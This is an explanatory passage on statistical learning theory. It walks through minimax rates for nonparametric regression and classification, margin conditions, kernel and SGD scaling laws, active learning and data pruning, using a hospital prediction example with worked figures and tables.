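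The third possibility is that f has a simple structure. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) studies functions that work in stages. Each stage computes several quantities from the previous stage's results, and each quantity depends on only a few inputs. For example, f might be an additive model, which is a sum of k separate functions of one measurement each. Stage i contributes an exponent of 2s_i*/(2s_i* + t_i), where t_i is the largest number of inputs that any quantity in the stage depends on and s_i* is the stage's effective smoothness. The smallest of these exponents applies to the whole function.

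For an additive model with s = 1, the exponent is 2/3 for any number of measurements. With 100 measurements, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data, instead of the 2^51 times it would take without the additive structure. If the stages combine measurements in pairs, t is 2 and the exponent is 1/2.

The effective smoothness of a stage is its own smoothness multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage, with later values above 1 counted as 1. A rough later stage can magnify errors from earlier ones. The square root, which has smoothness ½, turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into an error of 0.01. An additive model with s = 1 inside a function of smoothness ½ has an exponent of ½ instead of 2/3.

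Schmidt-Hieber proved that no learner can beat this rate on the class, provided that no stage has functions of more variables than an earlier stage supplies and that the density of the measurements lies between two positive constants. He also proved that sparse deep neural networks attain the rate up to a factor of log³ n, which is about 2,600 for a million records, though he thinks part of that factor is probably an artefact of the proof. This second result assumes that training finds a network that fits the records almost as well as any network of the given size. Any shortfall in the fit increases the error, and the paper doesn't prove that gradient descent avoids this.

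Wavelet methods, which approximate f by a sum of fixed, localised waves, can be stuck with the slow rate on the same problem. Schmidt-Hieber shows that if f depends only on the sum of the measurements and has smoothness s ≤ 1, the error of a standard type of wavelet estimator can fall no faster than n^(−2s/(2s+k)). For ten measurements and s = 1, the exponent is 1/6, against 2/3 for networks. This lower bound applies only to this type of estimator.

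Stone's bound still holds for the class of all smooth functions, even when the learner is a neural network. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that suitable networks attain Stone's rate but suffer from the curse of dimensionality unless one assumes more about f. Additive functions avoid the curse because they can't have independent bumps in all cells. In an additive model, raising the predicted stay for one range of blood pressure raises it at every age. With 44 intervals for each of two measurements, specifying a general function takes 1,936 independent values, while an additive one takes only 88. A faster rate therefore holds only for a smaller class, and a hospital that relies on it needs some reason to believe that its own f belongs to that class.

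### Is it easier to classify than to estimate a probability?

For yes-or-no decisions, the hospital could use a plug-in classifier, which estimates η(x) and treats whenever the estimate is at least ½. Its excess error over the Bayes error is at most twice the average distance between the estimate and η, and therefore at most of order n^(−s/(2s+k)). This exponent is half that of the squared error. For s = 1 and ten measurements, the exponent is 1/12, and at that rate halving the excess error takes 4,096 times the data.

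*Minimax Nonparametric Classification* (Yang, 1999) showed that for many classes of smooth functions, no classifier has a better worst-case rate than the plug-in approach, which estimates η everywhere. This holds even though a decision only requires knowing on which side of ½ η lies. If η is 0.9, for example, an estimate of 0.6 leads to the same decision. The hard candidates have bumps around the level ½, so the direction of each bump determines the correct decision in its cell. A wrong decision adds an error proportional to the height of the bump, h^s, rather than to its square.

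Yang's theorem assumes that the class contains such bumps. If η depends on a single measurement and can only rise with it, η crosses ½ at most once. The best rule is then a cut-off. The class of cut-offs has VC dimension 1, and the worst-case excess error is of order n^(−1/2). Estimating η itself is harder, and the distance between the estimate and η falls only like n^(−1/3).

Yang's rate is for the worst distribution at each sample size, so it does not contradict a theorem of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi about fixed distributions. By that theorem, if the estimates of η converge to the truth, the excess error of the plug-in classifier becomes vanishingly small compared with the estimation error.

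### How often the label is nearly a coin toss

The slow rates come from patients whose η is very close to ½, so assuming that such patients are rare or absent can give faster rates. The simplest such assumption is that |2η(x) − 1| is at least some u > 0 for every patient. With u = 0.1, for instance, every patient's η(x) is either at least 0.55 or at most 0.45.

For a class of VC dimension d, we can again use the candidates with d shattered readings. The learner needs about 1/u² records of a reading to find the better label. Readings with fewer records can have a total probability of about d/(n·u²), and choosing the wrong label for one of them raises the error probability by u for each patient with that reading. Multiplying the two gives an excess error of order d/(n·u). The total probability must be at most 1, so u must be at least √(d/n). For smaller u, the ordinary floor of order √(d/n)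 applies. Massart and Nédélec prove the d/(n·u) lower bound for every class of finite VC dimension in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*.

With d = 100 and a million records, the bound (ignoring constants) is 1% for u up to 0.01, 0.1% for u = 0.1, and 0.01% for u = 1, where the labels have no noise. The bound thus moves from the agnostic rate to the realizable one as u increases. For some classes, which Massart and Nédélec call rich, the lower bound has an additional logarithmic factor.

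A hospital can rarely promise that no patient is a borderline case. The margin condition of Mammen and Tsybakov is milder. In the form that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use, it requires constants C and α ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

probability that 0 < |η(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most C·t^α

With α = 0, the condition restricts nothing. With α = 1, halving the distance from ½ halves the permitted share of patients. With very large α, the condition is close to requiring that η stay away from ½. Patients with η exactly ½ don't count toward the share, since either decision is equally good for them.

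The condition helps because a good rule can disagree with the best one only on a few patients. If it disagreed on many, most of them would have η well away from ½, and the excess error would be large. An excess error of ε allows disagreement on a share of at most about ε^(α/(1+α)). Chance affects the comparison of the two rules only through these patients, so its size is about the square root of their share divided by n. Setting this equal to ε gives, for a class of finite VC dimension,

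ε of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

The exponent is ½ for α = 0 and 2/3 for α = 1, and it approaches 1 as α grows. Tsybakov proved a similar rate for richer classes, where the logarithm of the number of decision regions distinguishable at precision ε is of order ε^-ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. Smoother boundaries between the "treat" and "leave" regions have a smaller ρ. The exponent is then (1 + α)/(2 + α + αρ), so a rougher boundary lowers the exponent only when α is above zero. With ρ = ½, the exponent is ½ for α = 0 and 4/7 for α = 1, and it stays below 2/3 for all α.

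### Rates beyond 1/n

These results suggested to some researchers that 1/n was the fastest possible rate and that plug-in classifiers were inferior to ERM. Audibert and Tsybakov refuted both conjectures by assuming that η itself is smooth, not that the boundary is. If the density of the measurements also has positive lower and upper limits wherever there are patients, the rate is

n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+k))

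The formula follows from the bump construction. At the critical width h = n^(−1/(2s+k)), as before, the undecided cells have η within about h^s of ½. The margin condition limits their total probability to order h^(αs), and wrong decisions there add about h^s to the excess error per unit of probability. Multiplying the two gives an excess error of order h^(s(1+α)), which is n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+k)).

For ten measurements and s = 1 this gives the following.

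| α | Exponent | Data to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 4,096 times |
| 1 | 1/6 | 64 times |
| 5 | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 10 | 11/12 | 2.1 times |

The matching lower bound requires αs ≤ k. A single cell has probability about h^k. If αs > k, this is more than the h^(αs) that the margin condition allows for doubtful patients, so not even one cell can be hard. The exponent exceeds 1 only when (α − 1)s > k, which is outside this range.

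When s = 1, η can't jump. If it crosses ½ in the middle of an evenly spread population, the share of patients with η within t of ½ is at least proportional to t, so α is at most 1. A larger α requires a gap in the population, with few or no patients where η crosses ½.

The margin condition does not make η easier to estimate, because the class of possible functions is just as rich. When α is above zero, the error of the decisions can therefore fall much faster than the error of the estimated probabilities. A hospital that wants to tell patients their individual risk should plan its sample size using the slower rate.

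### Structured data and neural networks

García and Petersen studied labels without noise and measured the gap between the groups as a distance. Their geometric margin condition requires the share of patients within distance ε of the decision boundary to be at most C·ε^γ. The boundary is the graph of a function b, so a patient needs treatment if the last measurement is at least the value of b at the other k − 1 measurements.

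Without noise, one recorded patient inside a bump on the boundary is enough to tell whether the bump is there. For s = 1, bumps of width h can also have height h. There are about h^-(k−1) bumps, and together they contain a share h^γ of the patients, so a bump typically stays empty until n is about h^-(γ+k−1). The excess error is then of order h^γ, which gives the top row of the table. If the boundary must be convex, the bumps can only have height h². Barron functions, named after Andrew Barron, have limited high-frequency content, and networks with one hidden layer approximate them well even in many dimensions.

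| Boundary function b | Exponent in the lower bound | k = 10, γ = 1 | k = 10, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with s = 1 | γ/(γ + k − 1) | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Convex, with s = 1 | γ/(γ + (k − 1)/2) | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Barron | γ/(γ + 2(k − 1)/(k + 1)) | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The first row matches a known upper bound for neural networks, up to logarithms. For Barron boundaries, networks achieve an exponent of γ/(γ + 2), again up to a logarithm, which matches the lower bound only in the limit of many measurements. For k = 10 and γ = 1, networks achieve 0.33, while the exponent in the lower bound is 0.38. García and Petersen give no matching upper bound for convex boundaries. None of the three bounds covers noisy labels.

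A different kind of lower bound concerns whether training error reliably indicates error on new data. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer, at solutions where gradient descent with a large step size can remain stable. Stability penalises the network's neurons, but this penalty is weak for neurons that respond to only a few records, so the network can use them to memorise individual labels.

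How much memorisation this allows depends on where the data lie. Liang and colleagues consider data in a k-dimensional ball, where the share within ε of the surface is of order ε^α. (This α is unrelated to the margin condition.) They prove that for any method of estimating risk from n records, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least order n^(−2α/(k−1+2α)) for some network in the penalised class. The hard networks place their neurons in separate caps near the surface. For k = 10, the exponent is 2/11 if the data fill the ball evenly (α = 1) and 0.02 if α = 0.1. If all the data lie on the surface, a stable network can fit any labels exactly. The upper bounds are much weaker, with an exponent of 1/24 for the evenly filled ball, so the true exponent in that case could be anywhere from 1/24 to 2/11.

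Learning is easier when the data lie on a few low-dimensional pieces. If the records come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside the larger space, the gap between training error and risk is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithms, and the exponent does not depend on k. In simulations with data on 20 lines, the error of trained networks fell at nearly the same rate in 10 dimensions as in 500. Liang and colleagues also trained networks in 50 dimensions on labels with a noise variance of 1. With data on a sphere, the mean squared error against the noise-free target was 1.02, so the network had memorised the noise almost completely. With data on 20 lines and the same training procedure, the error was 0.07.

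## Kernel and linear regression: a precise definition of a hard problem

Suppose the hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay with a weighted sum of features. The features may be the measurements, their squares and products, or anything else it can compute from them, and there may be far more features than records. As before, the loss is the squared error and the excess error is the distance from the Bayes error. Least-squares regression looks for the weights with the smallest loss. Two numbers determine how fast its excess error can fall, and we can use them to define a hard problem precisely.

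### Capacity and source

Many features carry overlapping information, as weight and waist size do. A standard calculation replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and ranks these by how much they vary among patients. Their variances λ_1, λ_2, and so on are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. The *capacity* α describes how fast they fall:

λ_i of order i^-α, with α > 1

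If α = 4, the tenth component has 1/10,000 of the variance of the first, so a few components account for nearly all the differences between patients.

The *source* r describes how much the best predictor relies on the components that vary a lot. If its weight on component i is w_i, that component contributes λ_i·w_i² to the variance of the best predictions. The source condition is that

sum over i of λ_i^(−2r) · λ_i·w_i² is finite

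Since λ_i^(−2r) grows like i^(2rα), the components after the m-th together contribute at most an amount of order m^(−2rα). The problem is easy when r is large and very hard when r is close to 0. At r = ½, the condition requires the squared weights to have a finite sum.

The same two numbers describe kernel methods. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two patients' feature vectors directly, so a learner can work with infinitely many features without listing them. Each kernel has a space of functions whose weights on these features have a finite sum of squares. If r is below ½, the best predictor may lie outside this space, although functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to it. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) gives the example of a target that jumps from −1 to 1 at one point,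 with a kernel whose functions are all continuous.

### The rate that the data allow

A learner can estimate the weights of the first m components and ignore the rest. Ignoring the rest costs an error of order m^(−2rα), and with noise of variance 1 each estimated weight costs about 1/n. The sum of the two costs is smallest when m is about n^(1/(2rα+1)), and the excess error is then of order

n^(−2rα/(2rα+1))

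No learner has a better worst-case exponent. The proof uses the m components after the m-th. Each contributes about 1/n to the variance of the best predictions, and a coin toss decides the sign of its weight. One record carries evidence of order 1/n about each sign, so n records are too few to determine any sign reliably, and Assouad's method gives an error of at least order m/n. The source condition limits m^(2rα) · m/n to a constant, so the largest permitted m is again about n^(1/(2rα+1)), which makes m/n the rate above.

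*Towards Optimal Sobolev Norm Rates for the Vector-Valued Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2023) credits lower bounds under such assumptions to Caponnetto and De Vito (2007), Steinwart and co-authors (2009), and Blanchard and Mücke (2018). *On the Optimality of Misspecified Spectral Algorithms* (Zhang, Li and Lin, 2023) proves a version for every r above 0. This version requires the eigenvalues to lie between two constant multiples of i^-α, because the problem could be easier if they fell faster. The candidates all share one distribution of features and differ only in how outcomes depend on those features, so the bound holds even for a hospital that has unlimited records without outcomes.

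For functions of smoothness s in k measurements, 2rα equals 2s/k for every standard smoothness kernel, so the formula reduces to Stone's rate. A smoother kernel has a larger α, but the same target has a proportionally smaller r.

Whether some learner attains the bound was harder to settle for r below ½. Fischer and Steinwart (2017), in *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*, proved it only when the source condition itself ensures that the target is bounded, and called the remaining case a problem that had been open for decades. Zhang and colleagues closed most of it by controlling unbounded targets directly. In one of their tests, the target was unbounded, α was 2 and r was 0.2, and the errors of three different methods fell at about the predicted rate of n^(−4/9) between 1,000 and 5,000 records. For standard smoothness kernels, kernel ridge regression attains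 the bound for every r between 0 and ½, as *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* (2023) also shows. (Kernel ridge regression minimises the training error plus a penalty on the squared weights.)

### Problems that are hard for a single pass

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, looks at one record at a time and adjusts the weights in proportion to its error on that record. It has made one pass when it has used every record once. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues call a problem hard if

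r ≤ (α − 1)/(2α)

which is the same as 2rα + 1 ≤ α. On easier problems, a single pass with a suitable step size has the optimal rate, if SGD averages the weights from all its steps. On hard problems, the best exponent they could give for a single pass was 2r.

The reason is that SGD learns the components in order of their variance. The step size can't exceed a certain limit, or the method becomes unstable. With a constant step size, t steps are enough to fit component i once t·λ_i is about 1, so SGD fits roughly the first t^(1/α) components. One pass fits n^(1/α) of them and leaves an error of order (n^(1/α))^(−2rα) = n^(−2r). But the data are good enough to estimate n^(1/(2rα+1)) components, which is more than n^(1/α) on a hard problem. More steps on the same records close the gap. The number of steps should be about n^(α/(2rα+1)), or

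n^((α − 1 − 2rα)/(1 + 2rα)) passes

When α = 4 and r = ¼, r is below the threshold of 3/8, so the problem is hard. The optimal exponent is 2/3, the exponent for one pass is ½, and the best number of passes grows as the cube root of n. The table ignores constants and gives errors as fractions of the variance of the best predictions.

| Records | Components that one pass fits | Components worth fitting | Best number of passes | Error after one pass | Error after the best number |
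|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1 million | 32 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 178 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |

Extra passes help because one pass leaves most of the useful information in the data unused. Beyond the best number of passes, the error rises again because SGD starts to fit noise. The difficulty comes from the algorithm, since kernel ridge regression can reach the exponent 2/3 on the same data.

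The theorem of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also depends on a number μ between 1/α and 1. It limits how far a function in the kernel's space can rise above its average size, and a small μ rules out tall, narrow spikes. If μα < 2rα + 1 < α, several passes reach the rate n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)). If μα is at least 2rα + 1, they proved only the rate n^(−2r/μ), reached after n^(1/μ) steps up to logarithms. In the example with μ = 0.8, this rate is n^(−0.625), between the n^(−1/2) of one pass and the optimal n^(−2/3). Standard smoothness kernels have a μ of essentially 1/α, so the second case doesn't arise for them.

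The main experiment used inputs spread evenly over an interval, with n from 100 to 1,000, and averaged each result over 100 repetitions. It compared four kernels, with α equal to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and set r = 1/(2α) so that the target function was the same in all four cases and the optimal exponent was always ½. With α = 1.5 and 2, one pass was enough at every n. With α = 2.5 and 3, the best number of passes grew about as predicted, like n^0.25 and n^0.5. So the same function can be easy or hard for single-pass SGD, depending on the kernel.

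They also fitted a linear model to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that the best number of passes increased with the number of images. They estimated α = 1.7 and r = 0.18, just below the threshold of about 0.21. From these estimates, the theory predicts exponents of 0.36 for one pass and 0.38 for the best number of passes, which grows only like n^0.05. The MNIST result is therefore much weaker evidence for the formula than the results on artificial data.

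### Is one pass really worse?

The exponent 2r in the 2018 paper came from an upper bound on the error of SGD, so a better analysis might have shown that one pass does better. For normally distributed features with exact power laws, *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. These bounds give exponents on hard problems of 2r for one pass and 2rα/(2rα + 1) for the best number of passes. In simulations with α = 2 and r = 1/8, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.25 and 0.33.

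Their model has M adjustable weights, which adds an error of order M^(−2rα) that no number of records or passes can remove. In the example, the error of a model with 100 weights cannot fall below 0.01%, so training it on more than a million records would gain little.

They also found that repeated records are as useful as fresh ones up to the best number of passes. In the example, 100 passes over a million records are as good as one pass over 100 million, and both take 100 million steps, so reuse saves records but not computation. This equivalence holds only for SGD, because a learner that made the best use of 100 million fresh records would have an error about 20 times smaller. The best number of passes grows with the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), another analysis of SGD in linear regression, reaches the same conclusion.

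### When noise takes over

Around 2020, several papers reported kernel learning curves that fell faster than the minimax rate. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) found that these curves fell faster because the data had no noise, rather than because minimax theory describes the worst case and the new results the typical case, as one explanation held.

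Without noise, n records determine about n components, and the remaining error is of order n^(−2rα). In the example, the exponent is 2 instead of 2/3. With a little noise, the excess error falls at this fast rate until it reaches about the noise variance σ². After that, the noise in each estimated weight matters, and the exponent drops to its minimax value. For r up to 1, the fast phase ends at about σ^(−1/(rα)) records, according to the formulas of Cui and colleagues. The slow phase fully sets in when n is well above the larger of σ^(−2) and σ^(−1/(rα)).

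Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 1% of that of the best predictions. In the example, the fast phase then ends at about 100 records, and the slow phase is established by about 10,000. A hospital that measured its curve up to 100 records and extended the line would expect the error to fall by a factor of 10,000 between 100 and 10,000 records. It would actually fall by a factor of about 20.

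These results assume the best ridge penalty at each n. Without a penalty, the excess error stops falling at the order of σ², a limit of the method rather than the data. Ridge regression also can't benefit from an r above 1, although gradient descent with early stopping can. The derivation assumes normally distributed features and takes one limit without full proof, but the simulations agreed closely with it.

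Cui and colleagues estimated α and r for three real datasets, to whose labels they added noise. Their estimates give the following exponents.

| Data and kernel | α | r | Threshold for "hard" | Exponent without noise | With noise, best learner | With noise, one pass of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or coats, polynomial | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odd or even digits, polynomial | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
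| Odd or even digits, Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.097 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Superconductors, Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.046 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The digits are an easy problem with one kernel and a hard one with the other. When predicting the critical temperatures of superconductors, halving the error takes about 33 times as much data at the optimal exponent and about 1,900 times as much with one pass. The measured curves agreed well with the predicted slopes but only partly tested the change of slope. With the best penalty, the clothing data showed only the fast slope in the range tested, and the two slopes for the superconductors were too close to tell apart.

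### Networks that learn their features

Kernel methods keep their features fixed. A very wide neural network can behave the same way if its weights barely move during training, which researchers call lazy training. Otherwise, training changes the features too. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) models both cases with a two-layer linear network on top of power-law features, where one parameter sets how quickly the features change. The network trains on new samples at every step, and the labels have no noise.

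They call a task hard if r is below ½, so that the target lies outside the space of the network's initial kernel. This includes every problem that is hard in the 2018 sense, and others besides. On these tasks the error after t steps falls like

t^(−2r) with fixed features, and t^(−4r/(1+2r)) with learned ones

Learning features nearly doubles the exponent when r is close to 0, but reduces the error by at most a constant factor when r is above ½.

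The improvement comes from growth in the weights. No weights with a finite sum of squares can represent a hard target, so the weights keep growing during training. In a two-layer network, larger weights in one layer speed up learning in the other. If the error falls like t^(−χ), this speed-up makes t steps equivalent to about t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. The error is therefore of order t^(−2r(2−χ)), so χ = 2r(2 − χ), which gives χ = 4r/(1 + 2r). If r is above ½, the weights settle at a finite size and the speed-up stays constant.

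Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks. It closely matched the error of four-layer networks fitted to functions on a circle, and of image classifiers trained on about a million generated digits. On five million small colour images, the error first followed the formula and later fell faster, so their model leaves out something that real networks do.

### Why this does not contradict the bound

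Some of these exponents are larger than the minimax exponent for noisy data, as the second row shows.

| α | r | Minimax, with noise | Kernel regression, no noise | Training steps, fixed features | Training steps, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In that row even the network with fixed features exceeds 0.43, so feature learning can't explain this. The minimax floor comes from noise, which the model doesn't have. The exponents in the last two columns are also for the number of training steps, in the limit where each step uses a large batch of fresh records, and not for the sample size. The two values of 0.67 in the first row match by coincidence.

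Bordelon and colleagues also analysed a network trained to convergence on a fixed set of n records. Its error falls like n^(−2rα) for r up to 1. In their model, feature learning speeds up training but does not improve this exponent. With noisy labels, the minimax bound applies to neural networks too. As with Stone's rate, they can have a better exponent only on a smaller class of targets.

According to Lin and colleagues, Ren and co-authors derived power laws in 2025 for nonlinear two-layer networks trained in one pass, when the network that generates the labels follows a power law. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, apply the exponent 2rα/(2rα + 1) to transformers, the networks behind language models, and argue that training improves the exponent if it makes the eigenvalues fall faster. Their evidence is weak because they derive the rate from an upper bound without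 proving a lower one, and the eigenvalue condition they print doesn't lead to their formula. They also hold r fixed while α increases. In the spline experiments of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, α rose from 1.5 to 3 but r halved, so the optimal exponent remained ½. Steeper eigenvalues improve the optimal exponent only if the product rα increases, which requires the leading components to capture more of the target.

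## Chosen examples, selected data and tests that differ from training

The bounds so far assume that the hospital's records are independent random examples and that new patients come from the same population. If the records are not independent random examples, the error can fall exponentially where the earlier bounds allow only a power of n. When new patients come from a different population, even a large sample may contain little information about them.

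### Choosing which patients to label

Suppose the hospital has a large store of blood readings and pays a specialist to decide from a patient's file whether that patient needed treatment. In *active learning*, the learner picks each file after seeing the labels of the earlier ones, and n is the number of labels the hospital pays for.

For the class of single cut-offs, with readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error with n random files is about 1/(2n), as before. A learner that chooses its files can start with the middle reading, discard the half of the range that the answer rules out, and repeat. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak bound the resulting error by 2^-(n+1). Ten chosen labels therefore bring the error to at most 0.05%, which takes about 1,000 random labels, and twenty chosen labels match about a million random ones.

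No learner can improve on this, because n yes-or-no answers have only 2^n possible outcomes. The learner can therefore end up with at most 2^n different cut-offs, and some true cut-off is at least 2^-(n+1) away from all of them.

Choosing which readings to label reduces only the number of labels needed. The hospital still needs about a million stored readings to place the cut-off that precisely, because the learner can't request a label for a reading that falls between two neighbouring ones on file.

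Whether binary search works also depends on the class. Suppose the rule is an interval that covers only one of 1,000 equally common readings. Each "leave" answer rules out one candidate, so the learner needs about 500 questions on average to find the treated reading, and an error below 1/1,000 takes on the order of 1,000 labels, as it does with random examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) traces the general pattern to a 2015 theorem of Hanneke and Yang, which uses the *star number* of a class. This is the size of the largest set of readings with the following property: for some rule in the class, and for each reading in the set, another rule in the class gives a different answer on that reading and the same answers on the rest of the set. The star number is 2 for cut-offs, with one reading on each side of the cut, and infinite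 for intervals. When labels have no noise and the class is infinite, the worst-case number of labels is of order log(1/ε) if the star number is finite and at least of order 1/ε if it is not.

For intervals, the worst case again depends on ε. If the true interval covers 5% of patients, it takes about 20 random labels to find someone inside it. Two binary searches of ten labels each then locate the ends to within 0.1% in total. Reaching the same accuracy with random labels alone would take about 1,000.

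Straight-line rules for two measurements also have an infinite star number. If the patients' measurements lie on a circle, a line can separate any one patient from the rest, which recreates the interval problem. But if the learner can ask for the label of any pair of measurements, including pairs off the circle, the number of labels it needs falls to order log(1/ε). Intervals stay hard even with these queries. Wang and Dughmi conjecture a condition that separates classes like straight-line rules from classes like intervals, but nobody has proved it. In a hospital, such queries are mostly theoretical because invented patients have no recorded outcomes.

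### Noise near the cut-off

Binary search can still work when some labels are wrong, provided each is right with probability at least ½ + c. The learner assigns a probability to every possible position of the cut-off and asks for the label of the reading at the median. If the label is "treat", it multiplies the probability of all lower cut-offs by 1 + 2c and that of all higher ones by 1 − 2c, then moves to the new median. Castro and Nowak analyse a version due to Burnashev and Zigangirov, whose expected excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels n and is at most √2·e^(−nc²/2). If labels are right 90% of the time, about 100 of them keep the expected excess error below 0.05%. If they are right 60% of the time, the same guarantee takes about 1,600.

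The exponential gain is lost when labels become noisier the closer a patient is to the cut-off. Castro and Nowak describe this with a number κ ≥ 1:

|η(x) − ½| is of order |x − cut-off|^(κ−1)

With κ = 1, η jumps across ½ at the cut-off. With κ = 2 it crosses in a straight slope, which they think the most likely case in practice, since errors in measuring the readings smooth out any jump. (This is the margin condition with α = 1/(κ − 1).)

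The two-candidate method gives the exponents. Move the cut-off by a small distance h. Between the two positions, η differs from ½ by about h^(κ−1), so one label there carries evidence of order h^(2κ−2). An active learner can spend all its n labels in that stretch, and it fails to tell the candidates apart as long as n·h^(2κ−2) is below a constant. A passive learner gets only about n·h labels there, so for it the quantity is n·h^(2κ−1). In both cases the wrong cut-off costs h^κ, since it affects a share h of patients and adds about h^(κ−1) for each. Solving for h gives

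active: n^(−κ/(2κ−2)), passive: n^(−κ/(2κ−1))

| κ | Active exponent | Passive exponent | Labels to halve the excess error, active | Labels to halve it, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | 1 | a fixed number more | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 3.5 times | 3.7 times |

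For κ = 2 and 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, the excess error is 0.01% if the learner chooses which examples to label and 0.2% if they are drawn at random. Reaching 0.01% with random examples would take a million labels. As κ grows, both exponents approach ½ and the advantage of choosing examples disappears.

Castro and Nowak prove that no way of choosing examples can make the error fall faster than the active rate, and they give a method that matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The method runs the noisy binary search on three grids of readings, each shifted slightly from the others. The answer for a reading almost exactly at the cut-off is little better than a coin toss, and at most one of the three grids can have a point that close.

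Most of the advantage of active learning can vanish when there are several measurements. If the boundary between "treat" and "leave" has smoothness s in k dimensions, and ρ = (k − 1)/s, the exponents are κ/(2κ + ρ − 2) with active learning and κ/(2κ + ρ − 1) without. For ten measurements, s = 1 and κ = 2, they are 2/11 and 1/6, so halving the excess error takes about 45 times the labels with active learning and 64 times without. The learner has to locate a whole surface, and choosing which points to label speeds up the search only in the one direction that crosses it. Castro and Nowak also observe that practical active learners often do well with a few labels and later fall behind random sampling, apparently because the first few labels misdirect them.

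### When no rule is perfect

The noise conditions above guarantee that patients who are hard to classify cluster around one boundary. The agnostic case has no such guarantee. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises researchers' long-held pessimistic view that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than passive learning in this case.

In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) overturned that view for every class. A passive learner such as that of Mathiasen and colleagues needs on the order of L*·d/ε² examples for excess error ε, plus a smaller term of order d/ε. Hanneke proved that, for the best active learner, the leading term is of order L*²·d/ε².

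The hard distributions for noisy labels show where the factor comes from. Their d rare readings make up a share of about 2L* of patients, so if the labels lean to one side by c, an excess error of ε corresponds to c of order ε/L*. Finding which way one reading leans takes about 1/c² labels, or L*²/ε², so all d readings take about dL*²/ε². Choosing which patients to label cannot reduce that, because the learner can find a reading's lean only from repeated noisy labels of that reading. The passive learner needs about 1/(2L*) times as many labels because most of its examples are ordinary patients, whose labels give no information about the rare readings.

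In this construction the difficult patients are easy to recognise. For a general class the learner has to find them, and in earlier analyses this search added a factor to the leading term. One such factor is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how large a share of patients nearly optimal rules can disagree about. For some classes it was large enough to cancel the saving. Hanneke's algorithm removes it from the leading term.

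With d = 100, L* = 10% and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, the hospital would need 10,000 labels instead of 100,000. With ε = 0.5%, it would need 40,000 instead of 400,000. Both counts grow like 1/ε², so the exponent is still ½, and the saving disappears as L* approaches one half. The smaller terms also matter. When L* is near zero and the rules are intervals, finding the one treated reading still takes on the order of 1/ε labels. To collect 10,000 labels from a group that makes up a fifth of its population, the hospital still needs about 50,000 patient records to choose from, the same order as the passive learner uses.

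### Discarding data after seeing it

Pruning a dataset can also make error appear to fall faster than the power law allows, if the learning curve counts only the records kept. Suppose a million records are labelled by the cut-off rule, and only the two on either side of the point where "leave" changes to "treat" are kept. A learner trained on those two has an error of about 0.00005%, but finding them required searching a million labelled records. A selected reading carries far more information than a random one because its position already reveals roughly where the cut-off is.

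In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) proposed pruning the training data of neural networks. In their theory, a linear classifier learns from a "teacher" classifier that supplies the labels, and they rank the examples by distance from the teacher's boundary. Keeping the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary, works best if the original dataset is large, and keeping the easiest works best if it is small. Pruning harder as the original dataset grows can then make the error fall exponentially in the number of examples kept. In experiments on three sets of labelled images, including ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the error of image classifiers fell faster than a power of the number of images kept. They also compared ten ways of ranking examples on ImageNet. The best existing method needed a label for every image and a lot of computation,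 while one of their own needed no labels and less computation and did about as well.

That theory covers only a linear model and assumes knowledge of the true rule, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws*. A hospital that knew the true rule would not need to learn it. Ranking without labels is a more realistic way to save money, since the hospital can rank the files first and pay the specialist only for those it keeps, though it must still collect all of them.

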